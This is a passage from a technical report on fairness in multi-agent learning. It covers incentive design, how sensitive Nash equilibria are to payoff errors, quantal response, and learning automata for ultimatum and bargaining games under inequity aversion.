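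Such payments are harder to set when the designer doesn't know what the agents want. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) covers games in which the state changes linearly and the agents' costs are quadratic. The designer estimates the agents' preferences from their behaviour. To learn more, it adds small random disturbances to the incentives and reduces these disturbances over time. When the preferences are known, the designer can make the social optimum the only equilibrium using incentives that sum to zero across the agents and therefore need no outside money.

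One of the agents might steer the others instead. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) studies whether a player can guide learners to a chosen point through its own strategy, without payments. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies how a player can learn to steer low-regret learners to a Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome when one player commits to a strategy first and the others respond.

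An agent that can steer others has little reason to steer them towards fairness. If agent 1 goes to Bach every night whatever happens, a low-regret agent 2 learns to join it, and agent 1 gets its favourite outcome from then on. Better learning algorithms offer only partial protection. Farina and Pipis report a result by Mansour and colleagues (2022) that, in two-player games with private information, a learner must keep its linear-swap regret low to stop a clever opponent from getting more than it could by committing first. Even then, the opponent can still get 3 in the concert game by committing first.

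### Games in which learning works well

In some games, all equilibria are good, so the designer doesn't need to steer. Anagnostides and Sandholm start from a condition introduced by Roughgarden. Let W(x) be the total payoff when the agents use strategies x, let OPT be the highest possible total, and let x\* be strategies that achieve it. The condition requires two numbers, λ > 0 and μ > −1, such that for every x,

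Σᵢ uᵢ(xᵢ\*, x₋ᵢ) ≥ λ OPT − μ W(x).

The left-hand side adds up what each agent would get if it alone switched to its part of the best arrangement. At a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by switching, so W(x) is at least the left-hand side. Rearranging gives W(x) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) × OPT. If λ/(1 + μ) is 0.9, every equilibrium achieves at least 90% of the best total.

Anagnostides and Sandholm prove that when this fraction approaches 1 fast enough as the number of agents grows, optimistic low-regret learning gets close to a Nash equilibrium. This condition can hold, for example, in a large market where each participant has little influence on the outcome. The concert game is far from meeting it. Its mixed equilibrium achieves only 2.4 out of 5, so the fraction can't exceed 0.48.

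In general, the conclusion guarantees only that almost all agents are close to their best replies. This matters for fairness because a shrinking share of agents may still have a lot to gain by changing strategy. In a system with a million agents, even 0.1% would be a thousand agents.

Random change can also produce a fair average without a designer choosing it. *α-Rank* ranks agents using a model of evolution. It represents each player by a population whose members occasionally try a different strategy, which may then spread. In a version of the concert game, the populations spend equal time at the two coordinated outcomes and almost none at the others. This result depends on the payoffs being symmetric.

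Roughgarden's condition also concerns only the total payoff. Two-player games with a constant total meet it perfectly because every outcome has the same total. They meet it even when the equilibrium gives one agent 90% of the total and the other 10%.

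## Why can a tiny change in payoffs overturn who gets what?

Learning agents have only estimates of their payoffs, and a small error can change the equilibrium completely. Suppose agent 1 chooses between two options and agent 2 has no move. The equal option gives each agent a payoff of 5. The unequal option gives agent 1 a payoff of 5 + ε and agent 2 a payoff of 0, where ε is a small positive or negative number.

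Agent 1 chooses the equal option if ε is −0.01, which gives agent 2 a payoff of 5, but chooses the unequal option if ε is 0.01, which gives agent 2 nothing. If ε is exactly zero, agent 1 is indifferent, so every mixture of the two options is an equilibrium and agent 2's expected payoff can be anything from 0 to 5. As ε increases past zero, agent 1's payoff goes from flat to gradually rising, while agent 2's payoff drops abruptly. Welfare also drops abruptly, from 10 to about 5 when measured as the sum of payoffs, and from 25 to 0 when measured as Nash welfare.

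Suppose the true ε is −0.01 and the rewards agent 1 observes vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. After trying each option 100 times, agent 1 still has about a 47% chance of ranking them wrongly. Cutting that chance to 5% would take about 54,000 trials of each option. If agent 1 ranks them wrongly, it loses only 0.01 per round while agent 2 loses the full 5, so the agent that could collect the data has almost no reason to do so.

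### When equilibria jump

If the payoffs in a sequence of games approach those of a limit game, and equilibria chosen from each game also approach a limit, then that limit is an equilibrium of the limit game. A Nash equilibrium requires each player's expected payoff to be at least as large as what they could get by changing only their own strategy. Both amounts change continuously with the game's payoffs and the players' strategies, so if this condition holds for every game in the sequence, it also holds in the limit.

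The reverse is not true. At ε = 0, tossing a coin between the two options is an equilibrium, but no game with a different ε has an equilibrium near it. *Continuity and sensitivity analysis of parameterized Nash games* (2020) notes that this one-sided continuity is common. As a result, there may be no continuous way to pick one equilibrium per game. In the example, any rule for picking one must give agent 2 a payoff of 5 for every negative ε and 0 for every positive ε, whatever it picks at zero.

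As Lehrer, Solan and Viossat (2011) proved in *Equilibrium payoffs of finite games*, two games can be arbitrarily close and still have completely different equilibrium payoffs. This table is a small case of their construction:

| | Agent 2 goes left | Agent 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 goes up | 5, 5 | 1 − ε, 0 |
| Agent 1 goes down | 5 + ε, 0 | 1, 9 |

If ε is −0.01, going up gives agent 1 a slightly higher payoff whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2 goes left and both get 5. If ε is 0.01, going down gives agent 1 a slightly higher payoff, so agent 2 goes right and the payoffs are 1 and 9. Changing two of agent 1's payoffs by 0.02 therefore cuts what it gets from 5 to 1. A shared signal doesn't help, since agent 1 would disobey any recommendation to take the worse row. The theorem also covers correlated equilibria.

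In other games, a small change in payoffs barely changes the equilibria but changes which one the designer chooses. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each get 1 for coordinating on one action and α for coordinating on the other. Both outcomes are equilibria for every positive α, but the usual rules for choosing between them switch from one outcome to the other as α passes 1.

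The same can happen in the concert game. If both agents' payoffs at Stravinsky rise by 0.01, every welfare function in this report is higher at Stravinsky, and if they fall by 0.01, every one is higher at Bach. Agent 1's payoff is about 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. A designer could avoid this jump by always choosing Bach, but that would ignore the fairness measure.

In almost every game, a small enough change in payoffs moves the equilibria only slightly. But how small depends on how close the agents are to indifference, and designers may put them close on purpose. For example, a mediator that steers agents with a tiny bonus δ can fail if its estimate of their payoffs is off by more than δ.

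### Two consequences for designers

A fairness guarantee proved for the estimated game may therefore fail in the true one. Suppose every estimate is within η of the true payoff. An equilibrium of the estimated game is then an approximate equilibrium of the true game, in which no agent can gain more than 2η by changing only its own strategy. The bound is 2η because the estimates can overstate the value of an agent's current strategy by η and understate the alternative by η. Stability thus degrades gradually as the errors grow.

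A tiny change in payoffs can eliminate a fair equilibrium. A designer who estimates ε at −0.01 can correctly prove that the estimated game's only equilibrium gives both agents a payoff of 5. If the true ε is 0.01, the only equilibrium gives agent 2 a payoff of 0. The equal outcome then lasts only if agent 1 is willing to give up the extra 0.01.

In a Markov game, the error can also affect earlier decisions. Suppose agent 2 must first choose between a guaranteed payoff of 2 and entering the state where agent 1 makes its choice. Entering looks worth 5 if the estimate of ε is negative and 0 if it is positive, so agent 2's decision flips whenever the estimate changes sign. Gonzales and colleagues point out that algorithms that solve for a Nash equilibrium in every state are vulnerable to this problem because their estimates always contain errors.

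The second consequence is that a designer can't reliably tune rewards by following the slope of the equilibrium outcome. Suppose the unequal option now gives agent 1 a payoff of 6, and the equal option gives it 5 plus a bonus b that the designer sets. Agent 2 gets 0 if b is below 1 and 5 if b is above 1. The slope of agent 2's payoff is exactly zero at b = 0, so a designer who starts there and follows the slope never reaches a bonus above 1. The designer could try several values for a single bonus, but that is impractical with thousands of adjustable rewards.

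(Some models of fairness contain jumps of their own, such as the drop in the proposer's utility in the ultimatum game.)

### Agents that sometimes choose the worse action

The standard repair is the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* to model how people play. Agents choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, and they take into account that others do the same. In the most common version, the logit form, agent i chooses action a with probability

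πᵢ(a) = exp(uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ)/τ) / Σₐ′ exp(uᵢ(a′, π₋ᵢ)/τ),

where uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) is the expected payoff of a against the others' probabilities and the sum runs over all of agent i's actions a′. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how often agents choose worse actions. (Many papers use its inverse, called precision or rationality.) In equilibrium, the formula holds for every agent at once. The same probabilities result if agents always choose the action that looks best after a certain kind of random noise, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, is added to each payoff.

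Return to the first example, with a temperature of 0.1 and ε = 0.1. The two payoffs differ by 0.1, which is 1 after division by the temperature, so agent 1 is e¹, or about 2.72, times as likely to pick the unequal option. It picks that option with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.73, and agent 2 expects about 1.34. Agent 2's expected payoff now falls gradually as ε rises:

| ε | Nash equilibrium | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
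|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 5 | 2.62 | 3.66 | 5.00 |
| −0.01 | 5 | 2.51 | 2.62 | 3.66 |
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 2.49 | 2.38 | 1.34 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.38 | 1.34 | 0.00 |

When the temperature τ is low, agent 2's expected payoff can again come very close to jumping. It can change by at most 5/(4τ) per unit of ε, so an error of 0.01 moves it by at most 0.125 when τ = 0.1, but by up to 1.25 when τ = 0.01.

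A high temperature makes agents miss out on payoff they could have gained. At temperature τ, an agent with n actions can lose up to τ ln n compared with its best reply, which is about 0.23 with ten actions and a temperature of 0.1. These mistakes can also hurt others more than the agent that makes them. When ε is −0.1, the Nash equilibrium is fair and gives agent 2 a payoff of 5, but at a temperature of 0.1 agent 2's expected payoff is only 3.66.

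The game doesn't determine which temperature the designer should use. The right value also depends on the units of payoff, which don't affect Nash equilibria. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by a thousand has the same effect as dividing its temperature by a thousand. The designer could instead fit the noise to observed behaviour. However, *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that the general model, which allows other kinds of noise, can fit any behaviour in any game. It therefore makes no testable predictions unless the noise is restricted, for example to the logit form with a single temperature.

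Quantal response also doesn't always remove the need to choose among equilibria. At a temperature of 0.5, the concert game has two logit equilibria, one in which the agents nearly always go to Bach and one in which they nearly always go to Stravinsky. At 1.25 or above, it has only one. At 1.25, each agent chooses its own favourite about 55% of the time and has an expected payoff of about 1.24. When both always go to the same concert, even the agent who prefers the other one gets 2.

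McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the temperature falls to zero, and that in almost all games this process selects one of them. But agents may have trouble reaching that limit by learning. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) argues that in some games, repeated logit responses converge well only when the temperature stays above a certain level.

### Learning through an equilibrium

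Because logit equilibria can change gradually with payoffs, a program can calculate how a small change in a reward would affect them. In the bonus example, the slope of agent 2's expected payoff with respect to the bonus is 5p(1 − p)/τ, where p is the probability of the equal option and τ is the temperature. With no bonus and a temperature of 0.5, p is 0.12 and the slope is about 1.05, so the designer can tell that a bonus would help. At a temperature of 0.1, the slope is about 0.002, and the designer can barely tell.

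Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018) applied this idea in *What Game Are We Playing?* to infer unknown payoffs from players' actions. They chose logit equilibria because jumps in Nash equilibria rule out this kind of learning. Their program starts with a guess at the payoffs and solves for the equilibrium. It then differentiates the equations that define the equilibrium, which gives a linear system for how the strategies would shift if the payoffs changed. Finally, it adjusts the payoffs to make the observed actions more likely, and repeats. Because the game solver can be differentiated, it can be used as one layer of a neural network.

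Ling and colleagues tested the method on a variant of rock-paper-scissors, one-card poker and a game about allocating security resources. They covered only two-player zero-sum games, which have a single logit equilibrium, and fixed the temperature at 1. A later paper, *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019), is about learning how rational the players are.

The method has a further limit for fairness, because a program can't determine who is better off from the players' actions without other information about the payoffs. Ling and colleagues note that adding a constant to every payoff leaves the equilibrium unchanged. In a zero-sum game, however, that constant moves the same amount from one player to the other in every outcome.

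### Adding caution to noise

Recent work combines quantal response with risk aversion to try to get a single equilibrium that changes gradually as payoffs change, in games that are not zero-sum. Each agent evaluates its strategy as if the other agent might shift towards whatever would hurt the evaluating agent most. A penalty limits how far this imagined shift can go.

Zhang and Mazumdar (2025) prove in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* that if two agents are noisy and cautious enough, the equilibrium is unique and moves by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the payoffs. If each agent has two actions, this multiple is about 5.7/κ, where κ measures the combined strength of the noise and caution. The condition depends only on the agents, so a designer can meet it in any game by choosing how noisy and cautious to make them.

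The result extends to Markov games only under stricter conditions. If the penalty grows at a rate of at most 1 and κ is 1, the proof works only for a discount factor γ up to about 0.15, so the agents would hardly consider the future. Raising γ to 0.9 requires κ to be about 51. A payoff change of 1, the full range of a single reward, would then move the strategies by at most 0.11, whereas one agent switching completely from one action to another moves them by 1.41.

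In *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026), Zhang and Mazumdar weaken the conditions on noise and caution and give a learning algorithm that converges to a stationary policy. For one common choice of penalty, though, the proof still needs a small enough γ. They trained it and two standard algorithms five times each on a pursuit task. Their algorithm had an average reward of 36.7, against 35.5 and 30.2 for the others, and its results varied least between runs. Some of their experiments fell outside the conditions of the theory, so its guarantees don't explain all of the improvement.

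Gonzales and colleagues extend the approach to large state spaces, where agents must approximate their payoffs. They report that agents trained this way do about as well together as agents that compute Nash equilibria, and cope better with partners trained separately. Their analysis confirms that more noise and caution increase stability but reduce performance.

None of these methods is designed for fairness, and a unique equilibrium can be a bad one. The concert game is symmetric, so if its two agents are equally noisy and cautious, its only equilibrium must treat them alike. Because they choose independently, each then gets at most 1.25. A method that guarantees a unique equilibrium in every game therefore can't let these agents coordinate reliably. In the first example, agent 2 has no move, so caution about other agents has no effect and any protection comes from noise alone.

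### Another meaning of "smooth"

In *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023), Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues call a strategy "smooth" if it gives each of an agent's n actions a probability of at most 1/(σn), where the designer chooses σ. The word does not mean that the equilibria change gradually. In a smooth Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching to a smooth strategy. A stronger version also requires the agents' own strategies to be smooth. Setting σ to 1/n removes the limit and gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

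The purpose is to make equilibria easier to compute without a shared signal. When the number of agents, σ and the tolerance are all fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium of the stronger kind. The problem becomes hard again if either σ or the tolerance shrinks too quickly as the number of actions grows.

The limit on probabilities makes the jump smaller but doesn't remove it. If σ is 2/3 in the first example, agent 1 can choose either option at most 75% of the time under the stronger version. It chooses the equal option 75% of the time when ε is just below zero and 25% when ε is just above, so agent 2's expected payoff still drops from 3.75 to 1.25.

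## What goes wrong when agents learn with a model of human fairness?

In the games so far, equilibria jumped because agents were choosing between almost equal payoffs. A model of human fairness can cause another kind of jump, and the best action may be right next to it.

Fehr and Schmidt proposed the inequity aversion model in 1999 to describe people who give up money to avoid an unequal outcome. De Jong and Tuyls say that learning agents often can't use inequity aversion or the Nash equilibrium directly, either because the computation is intractable or because the utility isn't smooth enough. Inequity aversion takes only a line of arithmetic to compute, so its problem is the lack of smoothness.

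### The formula

If n agents receive payoffs x₁, …, xₙ, agent i's utility is

uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents j. The first sum adds up how far the others are ahead of agent i, and the second adds up how far they are behind. The parameter αᵢ sets how much agent i dislikes being behind (it has nothing to do with α-fairness), and βᵢ sets how much it dislikes being ahead.

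Researchers usually choose a larger α than β, because experiments suggest that people mind inequality more when they have less than others. They also keep β between 0 and 1, because a negative β would make an agent seek inequality in its own favour and a β above 1 would make it destroy its own money to reduce its lead. For example, if β is 1.2, an agent with 60 facing an agent with 40 has a utility of 60 − 1.2 × 20 = 36. It could raise its utility to 40 by destroying 20 of its own money, which would leave both agents with 40.

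### The kink and the jump

Consider an ultimatum game over 100 in which both agents have α = 0.6 and β = 0.3. The proposer keeps x and offers the rest. If x is below 50, the proposer is behind by 100 − 2x, so its utility is

x − 0.6(100 − 2x) = 2.2x − 60.

If x is above 50, the proposer is ahead by 2x − 100, and its utility is

x − 0.3(2x − 100) = 0.4x + 30.

Both expressions equal 50 at the even split, so the utility doesn't jump there, but its slope drops from 2.2 to 0.4. The formula produces this kink because below half, each extra unit for the proposer narrows a gap that the proposer dislikes, while above half, it widens one.

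By the same formula, a responder that accepts an offer of y, where y is less than half, has a utility of 2.2y − 60, which is negative if y is below 27.3. Rejecting leaves both agents with nothing and a utility of 0, so the responder rejects any offer below 27.3. The proposer can therefore keep up to 72.7, which gives it a utility of 59.1. If it demands slightly more, the responder rejects the offer and the proposer's utility drops to 0.

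The jump comes from the rejection. If the responder had to accept every offer, the proposer's utility would continue to rise beyond 72.7 and reach 70 when it kept everything. And even a proposer that cared only about money would face a jump at 72.7 if it met this responder. (The caption to the graph of this utility in the original research gives 27.3 as the most the proposer can keep, but that is the responder's minimum.)

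The proposer's best demand depends on its β. For demands above half, its utility has a slope of 1 − 2β. If β is above 0.5, the slope is negative and the best demand is 50, at the kink. The slope is positive if β is below 0.5, and the best demand is then 72.7, at the edge of the jump. A designer who changes β from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the responder's share from 27.3 to 50. The responder's α has a more gradual effect. The smallest share it accepts is α/(1 + 2α) of the total, which is 27.3% for α = 0.6, 40% for α = 2, and always below half.

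### An automaton that learns how much to demand

De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, tested whether simple learners could find these divisions by trial and error. They used the continuous action learning automaton, which chooses actions from a continuous range rather than a list. Santharam, Sastry and Thathachar (1994) presented an early version in *Continuous action set learning automata for stochastic Optimization*, to find the best value of a function from noisy measurements.

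The automaton keeps a bell curve over possible demands, with mean m and spread s (the standard deviation). In each round, it draws a sample x from the curve and receives the utility of both the sample and the mean, U(x) and U(m). It then updates the curve:

m ← m + η × [U(x) − U(m)]/S × (x − m)/S

s ← s + η × [U(x) − U(m)]/S × {[(x − m)/S]² − 1} − ηK(s − s₀),

where S is the larger of s and a minimum spread s₀. De Jong and colleagues set the learning rate η to 0.05, K to 0.1 and s₀ to 0.00001.

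The mean moves towards samples that did better than it and away from samples that did worse. Suppose m is 60, s is 1 and the sample is 61. If the sample's utility is 0.4 higher than the mean's, the mean rises by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. The spread grows if a good sample lies more than one spread from the mean, or if a bad one lies closer than that, since both suggest the best demand may be farther away. The last term steadily shrinks the spread so that the automaton settles.

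This method has been proven to converge to a local optimum, a demand that is better than its neighbours, but de Jong and colleagues note that the proof requires a sufficiently smooth utility. This is because the update rule estimates the slope from the difference between two nearby utilities, and across a jump that difference has little to do with the slope on either side.

### Huge steps and empty rounds

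Suppose that the spread has shrunk to its minimum and the mean is just below 72.7. If the next sample is one spread higher, it may cross the threshold and earn 0, while the mean earns 59.1. The mean then changes by

0.05 × (0 − 59.1)/0.00001 × 1 ≈ −295,000.

One bad sample therefore moves the demand by about 300,000 in a game over 100. A sample at an ordinary distance from the mean is enough to cause this problem, although De Jong and Tuyls illustrate it with a sample 100 spreads away, which would practically never occur.

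The opposite problem arises when the mean is well above the threshold. Both demands then earn 0, so the mean doesn't move. The last term of the update rule still shrinks the spread by about 0.5% per round, which makes the automaton less likely to sample an acceptable demand. With a mean of 75 and a spread of 1, the chance is about 1.2%. After 138 such rounds, the spread has halved and the chance is about 3 in a million.

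De Jong and colleagues made two changes. To prevent huge steps, they limited U(x) − U(m) to between −S and S, so the bad sample in the example lowers the mean by 0.05 instead of 295,000. To avoid empty rounds, they assumed that the lower of two failed demands was the better one. If both demands earn 0 and the sample is below the mean, the automaton replaces U(x) with m − x, which pulls the mean down.

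Away from the jump, the limit affects about 1% of samples where the slope is 0.4 and about 65% where it is 2.2, so the paper's claim that it rarely takes effect there is true only for the smaller slope. At the larger slope, though, the limit only shortens the steps.

A later study, *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls, 2008), confirms that the jump comes from rejection rather than inequity aversion. It dropped the fairness formula and gave some agents a fixed strategy for the others to learn from. The method still needed both repairs, because agents that failed to agree earned 0, and without the limit on step size the mean could shift to values above a billion.

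### What the agents learned

In the main experiments, the agents divided 100 and all had α = 0.6 and β = 0.3. They began with equal shares and a spread of one tenth of a share, then played 10,000 rounds. De Jong and colleagues ran most experiments 1,000 times. They counted a run as successful only if the agents found a valid division, meaning one that nobody had a reason to reject, and kept it to the end.

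One preliminary test used β = 0.7 and no rejection, which puts the proposer's best demand on the kink. The proposer kept 50.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the kink alone did not prevent it from learning to make roughly the best demand. With β = 0.3 and still no rejection, the proposer learned to keep everything.

They then allowed rejection and also tried the Nash bargaining game, in which the agents make simultaneous claims. After a successful round of bargaining, any agent with a negative utility could cancel the division. The table shows selected results, including some that the same researchers reported in their survey:

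| Game | Agents | Repairs | Learning rate | Average payoffs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 2 | No | 0.05 | 72.3, 27.7 | 100% |
| Bargaining | 2 | No | 0.05 | 46.5, 46.6 | 0% |
| Bargaining | 2 | Yes | 0.05 | 48.2, 48.2 | 100% |
| Ultimatum | 3 | Yes | 0.05 | 41, 41, 18 | 100% |
| Ultimatum | 100 | Yes | 0.05 | about 1, but 4.4 for the last agent | 81% |
| Ultimatum | 100 | Yes | 0.005 | about 1, but 2.2 for the last agent | 100% |
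| Bargaining | 100 | Yes | 0.05 | about 1 | 45% |
| Bargaining | 100 | Yes | 0.005 | about 1 | 100% |

Learning succeeded every time in the two-agent ultimatum game, even without the repairs. This is surprising given the size of the steps beside the jump, and the paper doesn't explain it. But the proposer's payoff had a standard deviation of 5.5, compared with 0.2 in the test without a jump, which suggests that the jump still disturbed the learning.

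Two-agent bargaining failed in every run without the repairs and succeeded in every run with them. It is harder partly because both agents are learning. They also start with claims of 50 each, which use up the whole 100, so any increase in the total drops both payoffs to 0. Suppose that agent 1 samples a claim of 49 and agent 2 samples 53. The total is too high, so both samples earn 0, while the two means earn 50 each. Because agent 1's lower claim earned less than its mean, its automaton raises the mean to 50.1, even though agent 2's claim caused the failure.

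Even with the repairs, the bargainers together claimed only 96.4 of the 100 available. The loss was modest, and their shares were almost equal, as people's usually are in this game.

With 100 agents, an equal share is only 1, so a step of 0.05 is 5% of that share, compared with 0.1% with two agents. De Jong and colleagues had to reduce both the learning rate and the minimum spread tenfold before every run succeeded. In the ultimatum version with many agents, each takes a portion in turn and the last gets what remains. The last agent did worst when there were three agents, but with 100 it got more than twice as much as each of the others, because they each took slightly less than an equal share and left it the difference.

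### Why success was not guaranteed to be fair

A valid division can be very unequal. The worst-off of n agents accepts any share of at least α/(αn + n − 1) of the total. For ten agents with α = 0.6, that is 4%, so nobody would reject a division that gave one agent 64% and the other nine 4% each. The model averages inequality over all the other agents, so being far behind one agent has little effect in a large group. The learned divisions were much more equal than this, although the definition of success didn't require it.

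The agents also started from equal shares. De Jong and colleagues tried random starting points in games with up to ten agents and found little difference. In the three-agent ultimatum game, the first agent's average rose only from 41 to 42, although the standard deviation rose from 1.6 to 4. However, these starting points were all divisions that every agent accepted. If any agent rejected the initial division, automata without the repairs stayed where they were, and those with the repairs learned to ask for nothing.

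For example, suppose two bargaining agents claim 80 and 10. The second agent has a utility of 10 − 0.6 × 70 = −32, so it rejects the division. It should claim more and the first agent should claim less, but the repair for empty rounds treats every failed claim as too high and lowers both. The second agent's claim reaches zero first, and then the first agent's does too.

All the agents also had identical parameters. De Jong and colleagues expected private values to give similar results, but used shared ones because they make the correct solution easier to calculate. When responders differ, the proposer's expected utility can jump at several offers. Suppose some responders have α = 0.3 and accept 18.75, while others have α = 2 and insist on 40. If the proposer offers 40, everyone accepts and the proposer's utility is 54. If it offers 18.75, its utility is 62.5 when the responder accepts and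 0 otherwise. The low offer is better when more than 86.4% of responders would accept it, so a slight change in the population can cut the best offer by more than half.

### How exploration changes the offer

The proposer's utility drops abruptly when its demand exceeds 72.7, because the responder rejects it. The proposer's average utility over random samples changes gradually. Some samples exceed 72.7 even when the mean demand is slightly below it, and the share of rejected samples grows steadily as the mean rises. With a spread of 1, average utility is 57.8 at a mean of 70, 29.4 at 72.7 and about 6 at 74.

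Without the limit on step size, the automaton follows this average curve. Samples above and below the mean are equally likely, so the U(m) terms cancel on average, and the expected change in the mean is the learning rate times the slope of average utility. This may be why Rodríguez, Grau and Nowé, in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning Automata*, say the convergence proof requires only that the utility be integrable, which is possible even if it has a jump.

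But the peak of the average curve isn't at 72.7. A proposer that varies its demands has to leave a margin for error, because it gains only 0.4 from each extra unit and loses about 59 when the responder rejects. For a fixed spread s, the best mean demand balances these effects. If z is the distance from the mean to the threshold, measured in spreads, then

0.4 Φ(z) = 59.1 φ(z)/s,

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. With s = 1, the solution is z = 2.86, so the best mean demand is 72.7 − 2.86, or about 69.9. (With a spread of 5, the kink at 50 also has a small effect, which the table includes.)

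| Spread | Best mean demand | Average offer | Rejected samples | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.7 | 38.3 | 1.4% | 53.8 |
| 1 | 69.9 | 30.1 | 0.2% | 57.8 |
| 0.1 | 72.4 | 27.6 | 0.02% | 58.9 |
| No exploration | 72.7 | 27.3 | None | 59.1 |

More exploration makes the proposer offer more, even though its α and β stay the same. The extra money guards against rejection, so it shrinks as the automaton explores less. A designer who measured the offers early in training would overestimate how much the responder eventually gets.

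The limit on step size weakens this precaution. It caps the counted loss from a rejection at one spread, so the automaton moves closer to the threshold. With the spread fixed at 1, the mean settles at about 71.7 instead of 69.9, and the responder rejects about 16% of samples instead of 0.2%. The average utility is about 49.5, well below the 57.8 that the proposer could have had. The limit prevents severe failure at tiny spreads, but it reduces the proposer's earnings while the automaton is still exploring widely.

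The constant K controls how quickly exploration fades, and it has no obvious correct value. The study with fixed-strategy agents used 0.001, with a warning that a large K would stop the automaton exploring too soon. De Jong and Tuyls later used 1 and warned that with lower values the spread never shrinks enough.

Rodríguez and colleagues point out that the minimum spread must be larger when feedback is noisier, as it might be if people respond inconsistently to the same offer. They also object that the automaton needs feedback on both the sample and the mean, which is impossible in most practical engineering problems. For example, an agent bargaining with a customer usually can't make two offers and see how the customer would respond to each.

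Rodríguez and colleagues improved a different automaton that needs only one action per round. It stores a probability curve and adds a bell-shaped bump around each action it takes, scaled by the reward. This avoids the double feedback but not the shift in the offer. They stress that the automaton favours the action with the best surroundings, which may not be the best action. In the ultimatum game, with a bump of width 1, that action is again 69.9. To counter this, they narrow the bump as the automaton settles. Narrowing it raised the average long-run reward from 0.62 to 0.96 in a simple test without noise, but by at most 0.02 in two of the three noisy tests.

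### Making rejection gradual

A designer can also remove the jump by changing how agents respond to unfairness. In their survey, de Jong and colleagues observe that people seldom have a sharp limit on the share they will accept. Someone who wants 50% will probably accept 49.5%, but is somewhat less likely to accept 49%.

Suppose a responder always accepts 35 or more, never accepts 20 or less, and in between accepts with a probability that rises steadily. The expected utility of a proposer with β = 0.3 then has no jump, only a kink at 35, which is the proposer's best offer. The automaton handled a kink well in the preliminary test, so this responder should be easier to learn from. An offer of 35 also gives the responder more than 27.3.

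De Jong and Tuyls used gradual punishment in a two-player public goods game where each player could contribute up to 10 and the pool grew by half. Agents that contributed more could punish those that contributed less by taking 3 from them. Certain punishment can fail to encourage small increases in contributions. Against a partner that contributes 8, an agent earns 5.5 by contributing 2 and 5.25 by contributing 3. Certain punishment lowers both payoffs by 3, to 2.5 and 2.25, so the agent still earns more by contributing 2.

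They therefore made the chance of punishment one tenth of the gap in contributions. An agent that contributes 2 then has a 60% chance of being punished and an expected payoff of 3.7, while an agent that contributes 3 has a 50% chance and an expected payoff of 3.75. This gives the learner a slight incentive to contribute more. If punishment reduced the payoff by less than 2.5, contributing 2 would again be the better choice.

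In populations of 50 to 500 agents, average contributions reached about 9 out of 10, or more when agents could abandon partners that contributed less. But a third of these agents always contributed 10. In a population of 100 without such agents, the learners settled at about 7, roughly where the more cooperative half had started. The utility was an agent's own payoff minus its partner's, which is simpler than inequity aversion. The experiment therefore supports gradual punishment more than it supports the Fehr-Schmidt formula.

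### Where the formula misdescribes people

Even a perfect learner would copy people only as well as its model describes them. The survey cites Dannenberg and colleagues (2007), who estimated people's α and β from modified ultimatum games and then had the same people play a public goods game in pairs. The parameters partly explained how people played, especially when both members of a pair strongly disliked inequality.

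Other experiments count against the model. According to the survey, Charness and Rabin (2002) found that people often care more about increasing everyone's total payoff than about reducing differences. For example, someone who gets 40 either way might choose whether another person gets 40 or 75. With α = 0.6, the equal outcome has a utility of 40 and the unequal one has a utility of 40 − 0.6 × 35 = 19. An inequity-averse agent would therefore deny the other person 35 without gaining anything, whereas a person who cares about the total would choose 75.

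De Jong and Tuyls add that inequity aversion doesn't adequately explain how people play the traveller's dilemma. With a 2-dollar bonus and penalty, an agent that undercuts a claim of 100 by 1 dollar gets 101 while the other gets 97. Its utility is 101 − 4β, which is less than 100 if β is above 0.25. Mutual claims of 100 are then an equilibrium, as human play would suggest, but so is every other pair of equal claims, including 2 and 2, so the model doesn't explain why people choose the cooperative outcome.

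The parameters also seem to vary with the stakes. In a survey by de Jong and colleagues with 160 usable responses, people imagined playing the ultimatum game for 10, 1,000 or 100,000 euros. Average offers fell from about 45% at the lowest stake to about 25% at the highest, and the estimated α and β fell too. The money was hypothetical, and most earlier work found that stakes had little effect on offers. But if the pattern is real, an agent tuned on small sums would misjudge the threshold for large ones.

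### When some people have a stronger claim

The same respondents also imagined that one player was ten times as rich as the other. Rich proposers offered poor responders about 65% of 10 euros on average, while poor proposers offered rich responders about 30%. Inequity aversion can't explain offers above half. When a proposer keeps less than half, its utility rises by 1 + 2α for each extra euro it keeps, so it would prefer to keep more.

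De Jong and colleagues call their alternative priority awareness. Each agent has a priority pᵢ, which is higher if it has a stronger claim, and a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for how much that priority matters. The model replaces each payoff in the inequity-aversion formula with a perceived payoff:

x̂ᵢ = wᵢxᵢ/pᵢ + (1 − wᵢ)xᵢ.

If both weights are 1 and the priorities are 1 and 4, the agents perceive a 20–80 split as equal.

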